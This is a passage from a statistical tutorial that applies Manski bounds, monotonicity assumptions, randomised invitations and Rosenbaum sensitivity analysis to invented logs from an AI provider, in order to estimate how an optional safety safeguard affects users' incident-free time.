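Worst-case bounds work here because the provider is bounding shares of users, which must be between 0 and 1. They can't put an upper limit on the average time to a first incident, because some users might go for decades without one. Manski illustrates the same problem with wages in a 1988 paper. The logarithm of a wage has no obvious upper limit, so if some wages are missing, their average could be anything. But a researcher can still bound the share of people who earn less than any given amount, and so bound the whole distribution.

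Restricted mean survival time avoids this difficulty by counting no more than 90 days per user. If incidents occur at a steady rate, the worst-case bounds on the difference in incident-free days are about −53.6 and +36.4 days per user. The bounds are 90 days apart, the full length of the follow-up. The raw difference between adopters and non-adopters was 0.45 days.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that bounds of this kind are sharp at each point, but that the band they form also contains some curves that the data rule out. For example, a curve for S1 that stayed flat at 0.70 from day 30 to day 90 would be inside the band, but it is impossible because 267 adopters had their first incident during those 60 days, so S1 must fall by at least 0.00267. This doesn't affect bounds for a single date, but it matters for questions that involve two dates, such as how many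 incidents occur in the last 60 days.

### Why rare incidents make the bounds look absurd

S1(90) equals its lower bound of 0.396 only if all 60,000 non-adopters would have had an incident with the safeguard. Only 1,200 of them had one without it, so the safeguard would have to cause incidents for the other 58,800. The upper end of the survival difference is about as hard to believe. It requires that all 40,000 adopters would have had an incident without the safeguard, although only 2% of non-adopters did, and that the safeguard would have prevented every incident among the non-adopters.

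Worst-case bounds are more reasonable when the outcome is common. In Manski's 1988 example, researchers interviewed 106 homeless men in Minneapolis in December 1985 and tried to find them again six months later. They found 64, of whom 21 had a home. If none of the 42 missing men had a home, the share for the whole group was 21 in 106, or 0.20. If all of them did, it was 63 in 106, or 0.59. Neither extreme seems likely, but about a third of the men they found had a home, and it is easy to imagine the missing men doing much better or much worse.

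When incidents are rare, they also have little effect on the bounds. If no user had an incident, the interval would run from −0.600 to +0.400, endpoints that depend only on the share of users who adopted the safeguard. The 1,600 incidents in the logs move both ends up by 0.008.

### Capping the unseen risk

The provider may be willing to rule out the most extreme cases by assuming, for example, that the unseen 90-day risk is at most 5% in each group. That is, at most 5% of non-adopters would have had an incident with the safeguard, and at most 5% of adopters would have had one without it. U1(90) and U0(90) are then between 0.95 and 1.

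S1(90) is now between 0.396 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.966 and 0.996, and S0(90) is between 0.588 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.968 and 0.988, so the survival difference is between −0.022 and +0.028. Manski's original derivation covers this narrower range because it starts from any known range for the unseen outcomes, and 0 to 1 is the widest possible.

For a cap of c, the interval in the invented data runs from 0.008 − 0.6c to 0.008 + 0.4c, so its width equals the cap.

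| Cap on the unseen 90-day risk | Survival difference at day 90 |
| --- | --- |
| 100% (no cap) | −0.592 to +0.408 |
| 20% | −0.112 to +0.088 |
| 10% | −0.052 to +0.048 |
| 5% | −0.022 to +0.028 |
| 2% | −0.004 to +0.016 |
| 1% | +0.002 to +0.012 |

The interval in the last row excludes zero, but it rests on a cap that is only justified if the safeguard benefits non-adopters. Their risk was 2.0% without the safeguard, so a cap of 1% means that the safeguard would have at least halved it. In these data the interval excludes zero only for caps below about 1.3%, and setting any cap below 2.0% means assuming some benefit for non-adopters. With a cap of 2.0% or more, the data are consistent with a safeguard that has no effect.

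A cap therefore limits the size of an effect better than it establishes the direction. With a cap of 5%, giving the safeguard to all 100,000 users instead of none could cause at most 2,200 extra incidents over 90 days and prevent at most 2,800. The helpful safeguard described earlier, with an effect of +0.016, and the harmful one, with an effect of −0.014, both remain possible.

### What could justify a cap

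The cap applies to a group's average risk, so some users can be above it. The high-risk users described earlier have a 5.5% risk without the safeguard, but the adopters' average would exceed 5% only if more than 90% of them were high-risk.

The cap combines two assumptions that need different evidence. The lower end of the interval depends only on how the safeguard would affect non-adopters. The safeguard would have to multiply their average risk by more than 2.5 to push it above 5%. A provider can look for ways this might happen, for instance by checking whether users tend to become more persistent after a refusal. An increase that large seems unlikely for most refusal policies.

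The upper end depends only on how risky the adopters would have been without the safeguard. If the riskiest group of non-adopters that the provider can identify has a 90-day risk of 4%, then 5% looks generous for the average adopter of an optional setting. It would not be generous for OpenAI's limits on users who show warning signs of violence, since those users' risk without the limits could be well above 5%. Incident rates from before the launch would be better evidence in both cases.

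In medicine, *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis* similarly uses clinical knowledge to set limits on how long patients could be expected to survive after their records end.

The provider shouldn't simply use the highest risk in its logs as the cap. Lordan and Nobari (2025), in *Finite-Sample Non-Parametric Bounds with an Application to the Causal Effect*, make a related criticism of studies that use a sample's largest and smallest values as the limits for unobserved outcomes. They studied companies' market values, where the true extremes can lie far outside the sample and the resulting bounds can therefore miss the true effect. A cap taken from the logs has the same weakness, which the uncapped bounds on a survival difference avoid.

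### Manski's case for starting with the data alone

Manski recommends first working out what the data show without any assumptions, then adding assumptions to see how much each one narrows the result. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) calls the analysis without assumptions the "logical starting point". He bases this on the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which he named in 2003: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained."

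A provider might report the raw difference of +0.010 with its margin of error of 0.0015. That range is 0.003 wide, while the range from the data alone has a width of 1. The difference in width comes from assuming that there is no hidden selection. No one can test this assumption with the logs, because the unseen outcomes could match the observed ones whatever the logs contain. Manski remarked in 1992 that if researchers believe this about their data, no data can persuade them that they are wrong.

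The worst-case bounds also provide a common starting point for analysts who disagree about who adopts the safeguard, which Manski calls a "domain of consensus". One analyst may think that adopters are unusually cautious and another that they have already been through a crisis, but both have to accept the interval from −0.592 to +0.408 and can then discuss the assumptions they disagree on. This interval is also the widest that a sensitivity analysis can produce, which *Assessing Sensitivity to Unconfoundedness* (Masten, Poirier and Zhang, 2024) shows for a model that gradually relaxes the assumption of no hidden selection.

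Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, also criticises researchers who get a precise answer by changing the question. A provider that applies a safeguard based on predicted age could compare users just above the cutoff with users just below it. The two groups might well be similar, so the comparison could give a credible single number, but only for users near the cutoff. Manski would rather have a wide interval for the whole population. That seems too strict if the provider is only considering a small change to the cutoff, since the change would affect only users near it.

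### The complaint that the bounds are uninformative

This complaint is older than Manski's work. The statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed a similar worst-case treatment of missing survey answers in 1954. Manski recounts that by 1977 Cochran had concluded that the resulting errors were too large for the method to be useful.

In 1988 Manski replied that the bounds are often informative, and the study of homeless men supports him, though it bounded only a single share. In the same paper, he conceded that when people choose their own treatment, his approach can limit the size of the treatment's effect but generally can't show whether it helps or harms. For a provider with rare incidents, Cochran's complaint is largely right, because the interval always has a width of 1 and includes zero, and it hardly changes when the incident counts do.

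Manski later replied, more persuasively, that if defensible assumptions leave a wide interval, researchers should accept that they can't draw as strong a conclusion as they would like. A narrower interval isn't better if it depends on an assumption that nobody believes. Lordan and Nobari add that a wide interval can be better than a precise but misleading estimate when acting on the wrong sign would do serious harm. That could easily be true of a safeguard meant to prevent violence or self-harm.

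A provider still has to decide what to do when the interval includes zero. Manski favours minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. If the provider gave everyone the safeguard, the survival probability could be as much as 0.592 lower than if nobody had it. If it gave nobody the safeguard, the survival probability could be as much as 0.408 lower than if everyone had it. Considering incidents alone, a provider following the rule would give the safeguard to 40.8% of users, which limits the worst shortfall to about 0.24.

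That figure is close to the 40% of users who already have the safeguard because, when incidents are rare, the uncapped bounds contain little information except the adoption rate. With a 5% cap, the rule would recommend giving the safeguard to 56% of users, and the worst shortfall would fall to about 0.012.

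## Narrowing the worst-case bounds with assumptions that can be defended

A cap on the unseen risk is rarely enough to show whether the safeguard helps or harms. To learn that, the provider needs an assumption about how the safeguard works or who adopts it, or extra data from before or during the launch.

### If the safeguard never hastens an incident

Suppose the safeguard may delay or prevent a user's first incident, or do nothing, but never brings it forward:

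T(1) ≥ T(0) for every user

Manski introduced the no-harm assumption in 1997 under the name monotone treatment response. *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* (Manski and Pepper, 2008) compares it with several other assumptions.

It fills in some of the outcomes that the logs lack. A non-adopter who reached day 90 without an incident would also have reached it with the safeguard, and an adopter who had an incident would have had one without it. So U1(90), the incident-free share that non-adopters would have had with the safeguard, is at least N(90), and U0(90), the share that adopters would have had without it, is at most A(90). This gives

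S1(90) ≥ p × A(90) + (1 − p) × N(90) = 0.984

S0(90) ≤ p × A(90) + (1 − p) × N(90) = 0.984

The survival difference can't be below zero, and its upper bound doesn't change, so the range is 0 to +0.408. The lower bound is just the assumption restated, so a provider can't use it as evidence that "at worst, the safeguard does nothing."

A refusal policy can break the assumption that the safeguard never causes an incident, since some refused users retry with different wording and a few may escalate. If the provider assumes that the safeguard causes an incident by day 90 for at most 0.5% of all users, the lower bound is −0.005 rather than zero.

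The day-90 bounds also hold under the weaker assumption that the safeguard wouldn't raise the average 90-day risk of adopters or of non-adopters. The safeguard could then harm some users as long as it helped at least as many others in the same group. But each day on the curve needs its own version of this assumption. If refusals bring some incidents forward from day 60 to day 10, a lower bound of zero can be right for day 90 but wrong for day 30.

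### If one group is safer than the other

A plain comparison assumes that adopters and non-adopters would have had the same incident-free share under the same conditions. Manski and Pepper replace the equality with an inequality, which they call monotone treatment selection. If adopters are the safer users, they would do at least as well as non-adopters whether everyone had the safeguard or nobody did:

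U1(90) ≤ A(90) and U0(90) ≥ N(90)

If adopters are the less risky users, S1(90) is at most 0.99 and S0(90) is at least 0.98, so the survival difference is at most the raw difference of +0.010. If adopters are the riskier users, both inequalities reverse and +0.010 becomes the lower bound.

| Assumption about adopters | Survival difference | With the no-harm assumption added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.592 to +0.408 | 0 to +0.408 |
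| They are the safer users | −0.592 to +0.010 | 0 to +0.010 |
| They are the riskier users | +0.010 to +0.408 | +0.010 to +0.408 |

So the same logs can show that the safeguard works if riskier people adopt it, but only that it is no better than it looks if safer people do. For Trusted Contact, either group could plausibly be more likely to adopt. Limits on users who show warning signs of violence clearly select riskier people. But if 5% of those users had an incident even with the limits, compared with 2% of other users, the lower bound on the reduction in incidents would be −0.03, which doesn't show that the limits help. Assuming that adopters are riskier can show a benefit only when they have fewer incidents than other users.

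The no-harm assumption compares the same user with and without the safeguard, while the selection assumption compares different users under the same conditions. Manski and Pepper warn against confusing these two kinds of assumption, which is easy to do because people might describe both in conversation as "the safeguard goes with fewer incidents".

#### What could show the direction is wrong

If the safeguard does no harm and adopters are the safer users, then N(90) ≤ U1(90) ≤ A(90). More incidents among adopters than among non-adopters, beyond what chance could explain, would contradict this pair of assumptions. The invented data show no such excess, but neither would many data sets for which the assumptions are false. The earlier example of a very effective safeguard with riskier adopters also fits these logs, and its true effect of +0.016 is outside the range of 0 to +0.010.

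The assumption can also hold for risk without the safeguard but fail for risk with it. Suppose adopters are cautious people who would have had a 1.5% risk without the safeguard, compared with 2.0% for non-adopters. If non-adopters are impulsive, a refusal might help them much more, for instance by giving them time to cool off. If it cut their risk to 0.5%, they would be safer than the adopters, and the effect on all users would be +0.011. The upper bound of +0.010 would still be correct for the effect on adopters, because that bound depends only on U0(90) ≥ N(90).

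Narrowing the bounds on the full survival curves requires assuming that adopters are the safer users at every time, not just on day 90. This could fail if people adopt after a crisis and are at high risk for two weeks but at low risk afterwards. Manski and Pepper describe a wage study by Blundell and colleagues that imposed this kind of ordering on a whole distribution.

#### Using recorded traits

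Splitting users by account age did not narrow the worst-case bounds, but it helps here. In the earlier split, 0.8% of adopters with old accounts had an incident, compared with 1.5% of non-adopters with old accounts. For new accounts, the rates were 1.6% and 2.25%. If adopters are the safer users within each age group, the upper bound is the average of the two differences, 0.0070 and 0.0065, or about +0.0068. This assumption differs from assuming that adopters are safer overall, which could be true merely because more of them have old accounts.

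A provider may be able to defend the assumption that old accounts are at least as safe as new ones, even if it can't say whether adopters are safer than non-adopters. Manski and Pepper call a trait with a known ordering like this a monotone instrumental variable. Only 20% of new accounts adopted the safeguard, so the logs cover the other 80% without it, and S0(90) for new accounts is at least 0.8 × 0.9775 = 0.782. For old accounts, the lower bound from the data alone is only 0.394, but the assumption raises it to 0.782. The same reasoning slightly lowers the upper bound on S1(90). Together, these changes reduce the upper bound on the survival difference from +0.408 to +0.213.

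The lower bound stays at −0.592, which fits what economists have found with real data. Manski and Pepper, in *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, used aptitude test scores as the ordering trait. This narrowed the bounds little on its own, but adding the no-harm and selection assumptions made them fairly tight. Their 2008 paper warns that with many small groups, taking the tightest limit across groups tends to select estimates that are tight by chance, so the calculated range comes out too narrow.

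In *Concave-Monotone Treatment Response and Monotone Treatment Selection*, Okumura and Usui point out that Manski and Pepper's bounds on the returns to schooling were still wide enough to contain almost every estimate in the literature. They added the assumption that each extra year of school adds less than the one before, which cut the upper bounds to between 7% and 57% of Manski and Pepper's. A provider could try the same assumption with a refusal policy that has several levels of strictness, but not with a safeguard that is either on or off, because it has no successive steps to compare.

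### A cohort from before the launch

Suppose the provider also has 90-day records for a cohort of users from before the safeguard existed, and 98.1% of them had no incident. If users' risk without the safeguard hasn't changed since then, S0(90) is 0.981. The formula for S0(90) now has only one unknown:

0.981 = 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × U0(90)

U0(90) is therefore (0.981 − 0.588) / 0.4 = 0.9825, which is the incident-free share adopters would have had without the safeguard. Their share with it was 0.99, so the effect on adopters is +0.0075. The other 0.0025 of the raw difference would have existed without the safeguard.

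This works however users chose whether to adopt the safeguard. After the launch, 98.4% of all users had no incident, compared with 98.1% before it, an improvement of 0.003. If only the 40% who adopted could have contributed to that improvement, their average improvement is 0.003 / 0.4 = 0.0075. Hidden selection can't bias this calculation because it doesn't use the split of 400 incidents among adopters and 1,200 among non-adopters.

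The cohort also tests half of the selection assumption. Without the safeguard, adopters would have had a 1.75% risk and non-adopters had 2.0%, so adopters were somewhat safer to begin with. The cohort does not show how non-adopters would do with the safeguard, so the range for all users is still wide, from −0.585 to +0.015. The no-harm assumption narrows it to +0.003 to +0.015, which excludes zero.

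#### How much drift the result can take

What the provider has done is a before-and-after comparison, and it has the usual weakness of one. If the incident-free share without the safeguard has risen by δ since the earlier cohort, the effect on adopters is

0.0075 − δ / 0.4

A δ of 0.003 would cancel the safeguard's apparent benefit. It would mean the risk without the safeguard had fallen from 1.9% to 1.6%, which could easily happen over a few months. The provider might have released a better-behaved model at the same time, or more of its new users might have come through schools or employers. Similarly, if the classifier started to miss about one incident in six at launch, a useless safeguard would appear to have prevented 300 incidents.

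Drift matters more when adoption is lower. If only 10% of users had adopted, a drift of 0.001 would move the estimate for adopters by 0.010, which is more than the effect in the example. Lower adoption increases sampling error in the same way. With 100,000 users in each cohort, the margin of error on +0.0075 is about 0.003.

The provider can assume a limit on drift instead of assuming there is none. If δ is between −0.001 and +0.001, the effect on adopters is between +0.005 and +0.010. Manski and Pepper took this approach in a 2018 paper on how right-to-carry gun laws affect crime. Their "bounded-variation assumptions" were that crime rates without such a law could differ between years, or between states, by no more than a stated amount. To choose the limit, a provider could look at how much the incident-free share changed between successive 90-day cohorts before the launch. Past drift is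 only a rough guide, though, because launches tend to coincide with other changes.

#### Stable risk among similar users

Overall risk can change just because the mix of users changes, and the provider can correct for changes in the traits it has recorded. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) assume in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* that risk without treatment is stable only among people with the same recorded traits. Suppose that before the launch 98.55% of old accounts and 97.65% of new ones had no incident, and that 60% of the earlier cohort had new accounts, compared with 50% now. The earlier cohort's overall share without an incident would be 0.9801, and using it directly would give an effect on adopters of +0.0098. Reweighting the cohort to today's mix restores the share to 0.981 and the effect to +0.0075.

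Byun and colleagues studied whether the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid had reached patients of different races fairly. They used earlier data to estimate each patient's risk of dying without the drug. For each race, they then bounded the share of patients who received the drug among those who would have died without it. They expect stable risk to hold when the biological or mechanical causes of the outcome stay the same around launch. Those causes are more likely to stay the same for a virus over a short period than for a chatbot whose model and users change every few months.

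When Byun and colleagues placed no limit on hidden selection, their bounds were uninformative because deaths were rare compared with treatment. The invented provider's incidents are rare too, but it has outcomes from after the launch, which Byun and colleagues' method does not use. If 1.9% of 100,000 users would have an incident without the safeguard, that is 1,900 people. According to the logs, 1,200 of them were non-adopters, so the other 700 must be adopters. The safeguard therefore reached 37% of the people who needed it, compared with 40% of all users. With only adoption rates and earlier risk, the share of people who needed the safeguard and had it could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

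A cohort from a country where the safeguard is not yet available could serve the same purpose. The provider would then have to put a bound on the difference in risk between countries instead of the drift over time.

### Inviting a random half of users

A provider that won't withhold a safeguard can still randomise who is invited to use it. Suppose it invites a random half of its users, but anyone can switch the safeguard on. Among invited users, 70% adopt it, compared with 10% of the rest. In both halves, the incident rate is again 1.0% for adopters and 2.0% for non-adopters.

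| Group | Adopters | Non-adopters | Incident-free share of the whole group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invited | 35,000, with 350 incidents | 15,000, with 300 incidents | 0.987 |
| Not invited | 5,000, with 50 incidents | 45,000, with 900 incidents | 0.981 |

Because invitations were assigned at random, both halves represent the same population, so S1(90) and S0(90) are the same in each. The provider can compute worst-case bounds separately in each half and keep only the values that fall within both sets of bounds. Manski derived bounds of this kind in 1990.

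- S1(90) is between 0.693 and 0.993 according to the invited half, and between 0.099 and 0.999 according to the other half. The range that fits both is 0.693 to 0.993.
- S0(90) is between 0.294 and 0.994 according to the invited half, and between 0.882 and 0.982 according to the other half. The range that fits both is 0.882 to 0.982.

The survival difference is therefore between 0.693 − 0.982 = −0.289 and 0.993 − 0.882 = +0.111. The width of this range, 0.4, is the share of invited users who didn't adopt the safeguard (30%) plus the share of uninvited users who did (10%). A more persuasive invitation would narrow the range, and if every invited user adopted the safeguard and no uninvited user did, the provider would have an ordinary randomised trial.

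The no-harm assumption narrows the range much more here than it did alone. If the safeguard never hastens an incident, giving it to everyone would produce an incident-free share of at least 0.987, the invited half's share. Taking it from everyone would produce a share of at most 0.981, the other half's share. The range becomes +0.006 to +0.111. The lower bound is the difference between the two halves, which has a margin of error of about 0.0016.

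#### Who the assumption is about

Suppose also that every user who would adopt without an invitation would also adopt with one. Then 10% of users adopt either way, 30% never adopt, and 60% adopt only if invited. The invitation changes nothing for the first two groups, so the whole difference of 0.006 comes from the 60%, and the effect on them is 0.006 / 0.6 = +0.010.

This estimate doesn't require the no-harm assumption. A provider that plans to keep the safeguard optional and promote it may need only this estimate. For a provider that wants to make it mandatory, the important users are the 30% who declined even when invited. Yasenov (2026), in *Brief Overview of Treatment Effect Bounds*, makes the general point that estimating an effect for people who respond to an invitation is a different question from bounding it for everyone.

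Assuming that the invitation discourages nobody from adopting the safeguard does not by itself narrow the range for all users. Heckman and Vytlacil (2000), in *Instrumental Variables, Selection Models, and Tight Bounds on the Average Treatment Effect*, show that Manski's bounds reduce to their own when uptake follows a selection model of this kind. But the breakdown does show how much harm would cancel the benefit. The users who declined had a 2.0% risk. If the safeguard does nothing for the 10% who adopt anyway, it would have to raise the decliners' risk to 4.0% for the effect on all users to fall to zero. A provider can argue about whether a refusal policy would double the risk of people who didn't want it, a much more concrete question than whether there is any hidden selection.

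Swanson, Holme and colleagues (2015), in *Bounding the per-protocol effect in randomized trials*, did a similar analysis of a Norwegian trial that randomly invited people to a one-time bowel cancer screening. Nobody else could get the screening, and about two thirds of those invited attended. Using only the random invitations, they found that screening everyone aged 55 to 64 in the trial could lower the ten-year risk of bowel cancer by at most 0.7 percentage points or raise it by as much as 34.5. When they also assumed that screening wouldn't raise the risk of people who declined it, the range narrowed to a reduction of 0.2 to 0.7 points.

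They were less willing to assume this for deaths from all causes, where screening could have unintended consequences. Hidden selection in the trial was also large. Without screening, 16.2% of the people who would decline an invitation died within ten years, compared with 7.0% of those who would accept one. Anyone who simply compared screened and unscreened people would have mistaken much of that gap for an effect of screening.

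#### Getting the direction from the data

Some economists infer the direction of the safeguard's effect from the invitations. In *Threshold Crossing Models and Bounds on Treatment Effects*, Shaikh and Vytlacil (2005) assume that a person takes a treatment when a hidden score passes a threshold, and that the outcome occurs when a second hidden score passes a threshold. They don't assume a particular distribution for the scores. Roughly, the model requires the safeguard to change average risk in the same direction for users who adopt it readily and users who adopt it reluctantly.

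Invited users had fewer incidents, so under this model the safeguard's effect on incidents must be downward, and the lower bound is +0.006 without assuming that the safeguard does no harm. This is an advantage, but the model would be wrong if a refusal policy calmed people who chose it and angered people who had it forced on them. That possibility is the main worry for a provider deciding whether to make the safeguard compulsory, so the no-harm assumption may be better because it is more explicit.

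### When an invitation or a rollout does something else

All the results from invitations assume that the invitation affects incidents only by changing who has the safeguard, which statisticians call the exclusion restriction. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this. Swanson and colleagues note that a screening letter could have made people more aware of cancer and changed their habits even if they never attended. An invitation to Trusted Contact that mentions suicide might lead someone to call a friend without setting up the feature.

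If the invitation itself raises the incident-free share by 0.002, the lower bound under the no-harm assumption falls from +0.006 to +0.004, and a direct effect of 0.006 would reduce it to zero. The provider can reduce this problem by sending the other half a message of the same length and tone that doesn't offer the safeguard. Better still, both messages could contain the same information about where to get help.

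The provider should also count time from the day of the message in both halves, and keep everyone in the half they started in. The bounds above treat adoption as a single decision on that day. Swanson and colleagues say that bounds for treatments people can start and stop need more research. Where adoption is a single decision, the provider can repeat the calculation for each day of follow-up to bound the whole curves.

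A staged rollout looks like a free version of this experiment, with early users in place of invited ones. It often isn't, for several reasons:

- **The order may not be random.** Companies like to start with volunteers, staff or small markets, whose risk may differ from everyone else's. Comparing early users with late ones then brings back the hidden selection that random invitations remove.
- **The rollout may change other things.** If early users also get a new model or a redesigned interface, the exclusion restriction fails and the bounds no longer apply to the safeguard.
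- **Late users don't stay without it.** If they get the safeguard on day 30, the provider can compare early and late users only up to day 30. A rollout over two weeks says very little about 90-day survival.
- **News travels.** Early users may post workarounds that late users read before they have the safeguard.

Rolling out the safeguard in random order, with no other changes in the release and at least 90 days between waves, would avoid most of these problems, but a company that believes its safeguard prevents harm will not want to wait that long.

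### Balke and Pearl's tighter bounds

Manski's bounds use only the fact that the average outcomes, S1 and S0, are the same in the invited and uninvited halves. Random assignment guarantees more than this, because every type of user should be equally common in both halves. There are 16 types, defined by whether a user would adopt the safeguard if invited, whether they would adopt it if not, and whether they would have an incident with it and without it. In 1997 Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl searched over all the mixtures of types that fit the data and found the highest and lowest effects among them. *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* (Levis, Bonvini and colleagues, 2025) gives the result as formulas. The lower bound is the largest of eight expressions, and the upper bound is the smallest of eight others.

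For the invented data, the formulas again give −0.289 to +0.111. They can give narrower bounds when the invitation discourages some users from adopting the safeguard. Suppose that 1,500 of the 15,000 invited non-adopters had an incident, instead of 300, and everything else stayed the same. Then 3.0% of the invited half went without the safeguard and had an incident, compared with 1.8% of the uninvited half. If the invitation affects incidents only through adoption, at least 1.2% of all users would have an incident without the safeguard and would adopt it only if they were not invited.

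In the uninvited half, those people did adopt. Yet only 0.1% of that half had the safeguard and an incident, so the safeguard must have prevented an incident for at least 1.1% of users. Manski's lower bound for these data is −0.277, and Balke and Pearl's is −0.266. The gain is small when incidents are rare. A provider that found this pattern should probably first suspect that the invitation directly affected incidents.

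Recorded traits can also narrow Balke and Pearl's bounds, and Levis and colleagues prove that using traits never widens the bounds when invitations are random. In one invented trial, the bounds include zero when the traits are ignored, but become very narrow and exclude zero when the traits are used. Levis and colleagues acknowledge that this example is somewhat extreme, because the recorded traits completely determine who complies. The bounds narrow when groups with different traits react differently to the invitation, for example if it attracts old accounts and repels new ones. If the invitation raises adoption in every group, as most presumably do, averaging the groups' bounds will often give the original range.

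### Combining the evidence

A provider with both a pre-launch cohort and random invitations can use them together. The last column below adds the assumption that adopters are the safer users. For the rows with invitations, this assumption must hold within each half.

| Extra data | No further assumption | No harm | No harm, and adopters are safer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-launch cohort | −0.585 to +0.015 | +0.003 to +0.015 | +0.003 to +0.009 |
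| Random invitations | −0.289 to +0.111 | +0.006 to +0.111 | +0.006 to +0.010 |
| Both | −0.288 to +0.012 | +0.006 to +0.012 | +0.006 to +0.009 |

The no-harm assumption accounts for most of the improvement in the lower bound. Without that assumption, the bounds for all users still include zero with either kind of extra data, because neither kind shows how the safeguard would affect people who don't want it.

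The provider can also check the invitations against the pre-launch cohort. The invitations imply that S0(90) is at most 0.982, which is consistent with the cohort's 0.981. If the cohort's share had been 0.985, and sampling error couldn't explain the gap, either the risk without the safeguard had changed since the launch or the invitation had affected incidents directly. The provider couldn't tell which from the gap alone, but it would have reason not to combine the two.

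## Testing matched users with Rosenbaum's Γ

A provider with neither a pre-launch cohort nor random invitations can still use Rosenbaum's 1987 method to test how much hidden selection its result withstands.

### Pairing the users

For each adopter, the provider finds a non-adopter with the same recorded history, such as account age, past usage and earlier warnings. It matches only on what it knew at time zero, the day the adopter switched the safeguard on, and counts both users' time from that day. In the invented data, this gives 40,000 pairs and leaves 20,000 non-adopters unused. For now, we assume that every match is exact and that the matched non-adopters have the same 2.0% risk as the other non-adopters. The matched non-adopters then have 800 incidents, compared with 400 among the adopters.

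In 38,808 pairs, neither user has an incident by day 90, so we can't tell from the logs which would have had one first. Of the other 1,192 pairs, only the non-adopter has an incident in 792, only the adopter does in 392, and both do in 8. If the non-adopter comes first in half of those 8, the non-adopter has the first incident in 796 pairs and the adopter in 396.

### From Γ to a p-value

Γ is the largest factor by which unrecorded differences can raise one matched user's odds of adopting the safeguard above the other's. The odds are the probability of adopting divided by the probability of not adopting. At Γ = 1, the two users are equally likely to adopt, as in a randomised trial. At Γ = 2, one could have a 40% chance of adopting and the other a 57% chance.

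Heng and Kang (2024), in *Generalized Rosenbaum Bounds Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies with Treatment Doses*, write the model as

log-odds of adopting = g(recorded traits) + γ × u

where u runs from 0 to 1 and stands for everything hidden, and Γ is e to the power γ. The provider never has to estimate g, because it is the same for both users in an exactly matched pair and cancels out.

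Exactly one user in each pair adopted. If the two users' odds of adopting were a and b, the chance that the first user was the adopter is a/(a + b). Since the odds differ by at most a factor of Γ, this chance lies between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ).

The hypothesis to test is that the safeguard has no effect on anyone, so that T(1) = T(0) for every user. If that is true, then in each of the 1,192 pairs one user was going to have the first incident whichever of them had the safeguard. Call this person the riskier user. The non-adopter has the first incident whenever the riskier user is the one who didn't adopt. In the worst case, hidden selection steers the safer user towards the safeguard in every pair, as strongly as Γ allows. The chance that the non-adopter has the first incident is then q = Γ/(1 + Γ), and the test statistic is

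z = (796 − 1,192q) / √(1,192 × q × (1 − q))

The p-value is the chance of a split at least this favourable to the safeguard if it had no effect. Using the worst-case q gives the largest p-value that Γ allows.

| Γ | Largest chance that the non-adopter is first | Pairs expected | z | Largest p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.500 | 596 | 11.6 | below 0.000001 |
| 1.5 | 0.600 | 715 | 4.8 | about 0.000001 |
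| 1.75 | 0.636 | 759 | 2.3 | 0.012 |
| 1.82 | 0.645 | 769 | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 795 | 0.1 | 0.47 |

The breakdown value for this test, the Γ at which significance disappears, is about 1.82 at the 5% level (one-sided). *The PSMATCH Procedure*, from a SAS software manual, calls this value the tipping point, and *Comparison of Methods for Sensitivity Analysis of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* calls it the sensitivity value. The logs don't show whether the real hidden selection is above or below 1.82.

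More users would raise the breakdown value only slightly. With the same percentages, it would approach 796/396, or about 2.01, as the number of pairs grew. Statisticians call this limit the design sensitivity.

### Splitting Γ into two strengths

The worst case involves a hidden trait that determines with certainty which user in a pair has the first incident, but most traits are only loosely related to incidents. In 2009 Rosenbaum and Jeffrey Silber showed how to translate Γ into a less extreme trait, a method they called amplifying the sensitivity analysis.

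Imagine that one user in every pair is cautious and the other isn't. Caution multiplies a user's odds of being the adopter by a. Lack of caution multiplies a user's odds of having the first incident by b. The two strengths together have the same effect as

Γ = (ab + 1) / (a + b)

With a = 3 and b = 5, this gives Γ = 2. The cautious user is the adopter with probability 3/4, and the incautious user has the first incident with probability 5/6. The non-adopter has the first incident if both of these happen or if neither does, which has probability 3/4 × 5/6 + 1/4 × 1/6 = 2/3. This equals Γ/(1 + Γ) when Γ = 2. So Γ = 2 corresponds to a trait that triples the odds of adoption and whose absence multiplies the odds of having the first incident by five.

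To reach the breakdown value of 1.82, a trait that triples the odds of adoption would have to multiply the odds of the first incident by about 3.8, and one that only doubles the odds of adoption would have to multiply them by roughly 15. A trait that multiplies either odds by less than 1.82 cannot reach the breakdown value, however strongly it affects the other. The provider can discuss these factors with people who know the users, whereas few people have an intuition about Γ itself.

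The formula also assumes that the two users in every pair differ on the trait, but real traits are the same in some pairs. In the earlier example of a useless safeguard, low-risk users had 3.9 times the odds of adopting it that high-risk users had, and high-risk users had incidents at about 11 times the rate of low-risk users. The formula turns these into a Γ of 2.9. The incidents split only about 2 to 1, however, because many pairs contained two users of the same type. A breakdown value of 1.82 is therefore the least hidden selection that could explain the result, and a trait that is the same in some pairs would have to be stronger.

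Breakdown values can differ a lot within one data set. *Food choice mimicry on a large university campus* used purchase logs to study whether people copy the food choices of the person they eat with. The lowest value was 1.43, for adding a pastry to a breakfast drink, and the highest was 7.22, for adding a condiment to lunch. A provider that tracks several kinds of incident should expect a separate value for each.

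### What "no effect for anyone" leaves open

Rejecting the hypothesis shows only that the safeguard changed the timing of somebody's first incident. It could delay incidents for some users and hasten them for others. The test also does not measure the size of the effect, so by itself it gives no bound on the survival difference. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) says that Rosenbaum's method works best for testing this one hypothesis.

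An analyst can use the same method to test other hypotheses that specify every user's effect exactly, such as that the safeguard makes each user's time to first incident 20% longer. The effect sizes that the test doesn't reject form an interval. This doesn't work for the share of users who are incident-free at day 90, because each user's outcome is either 0 or 1 and a safeguard can't raise everyone's by 0.01.

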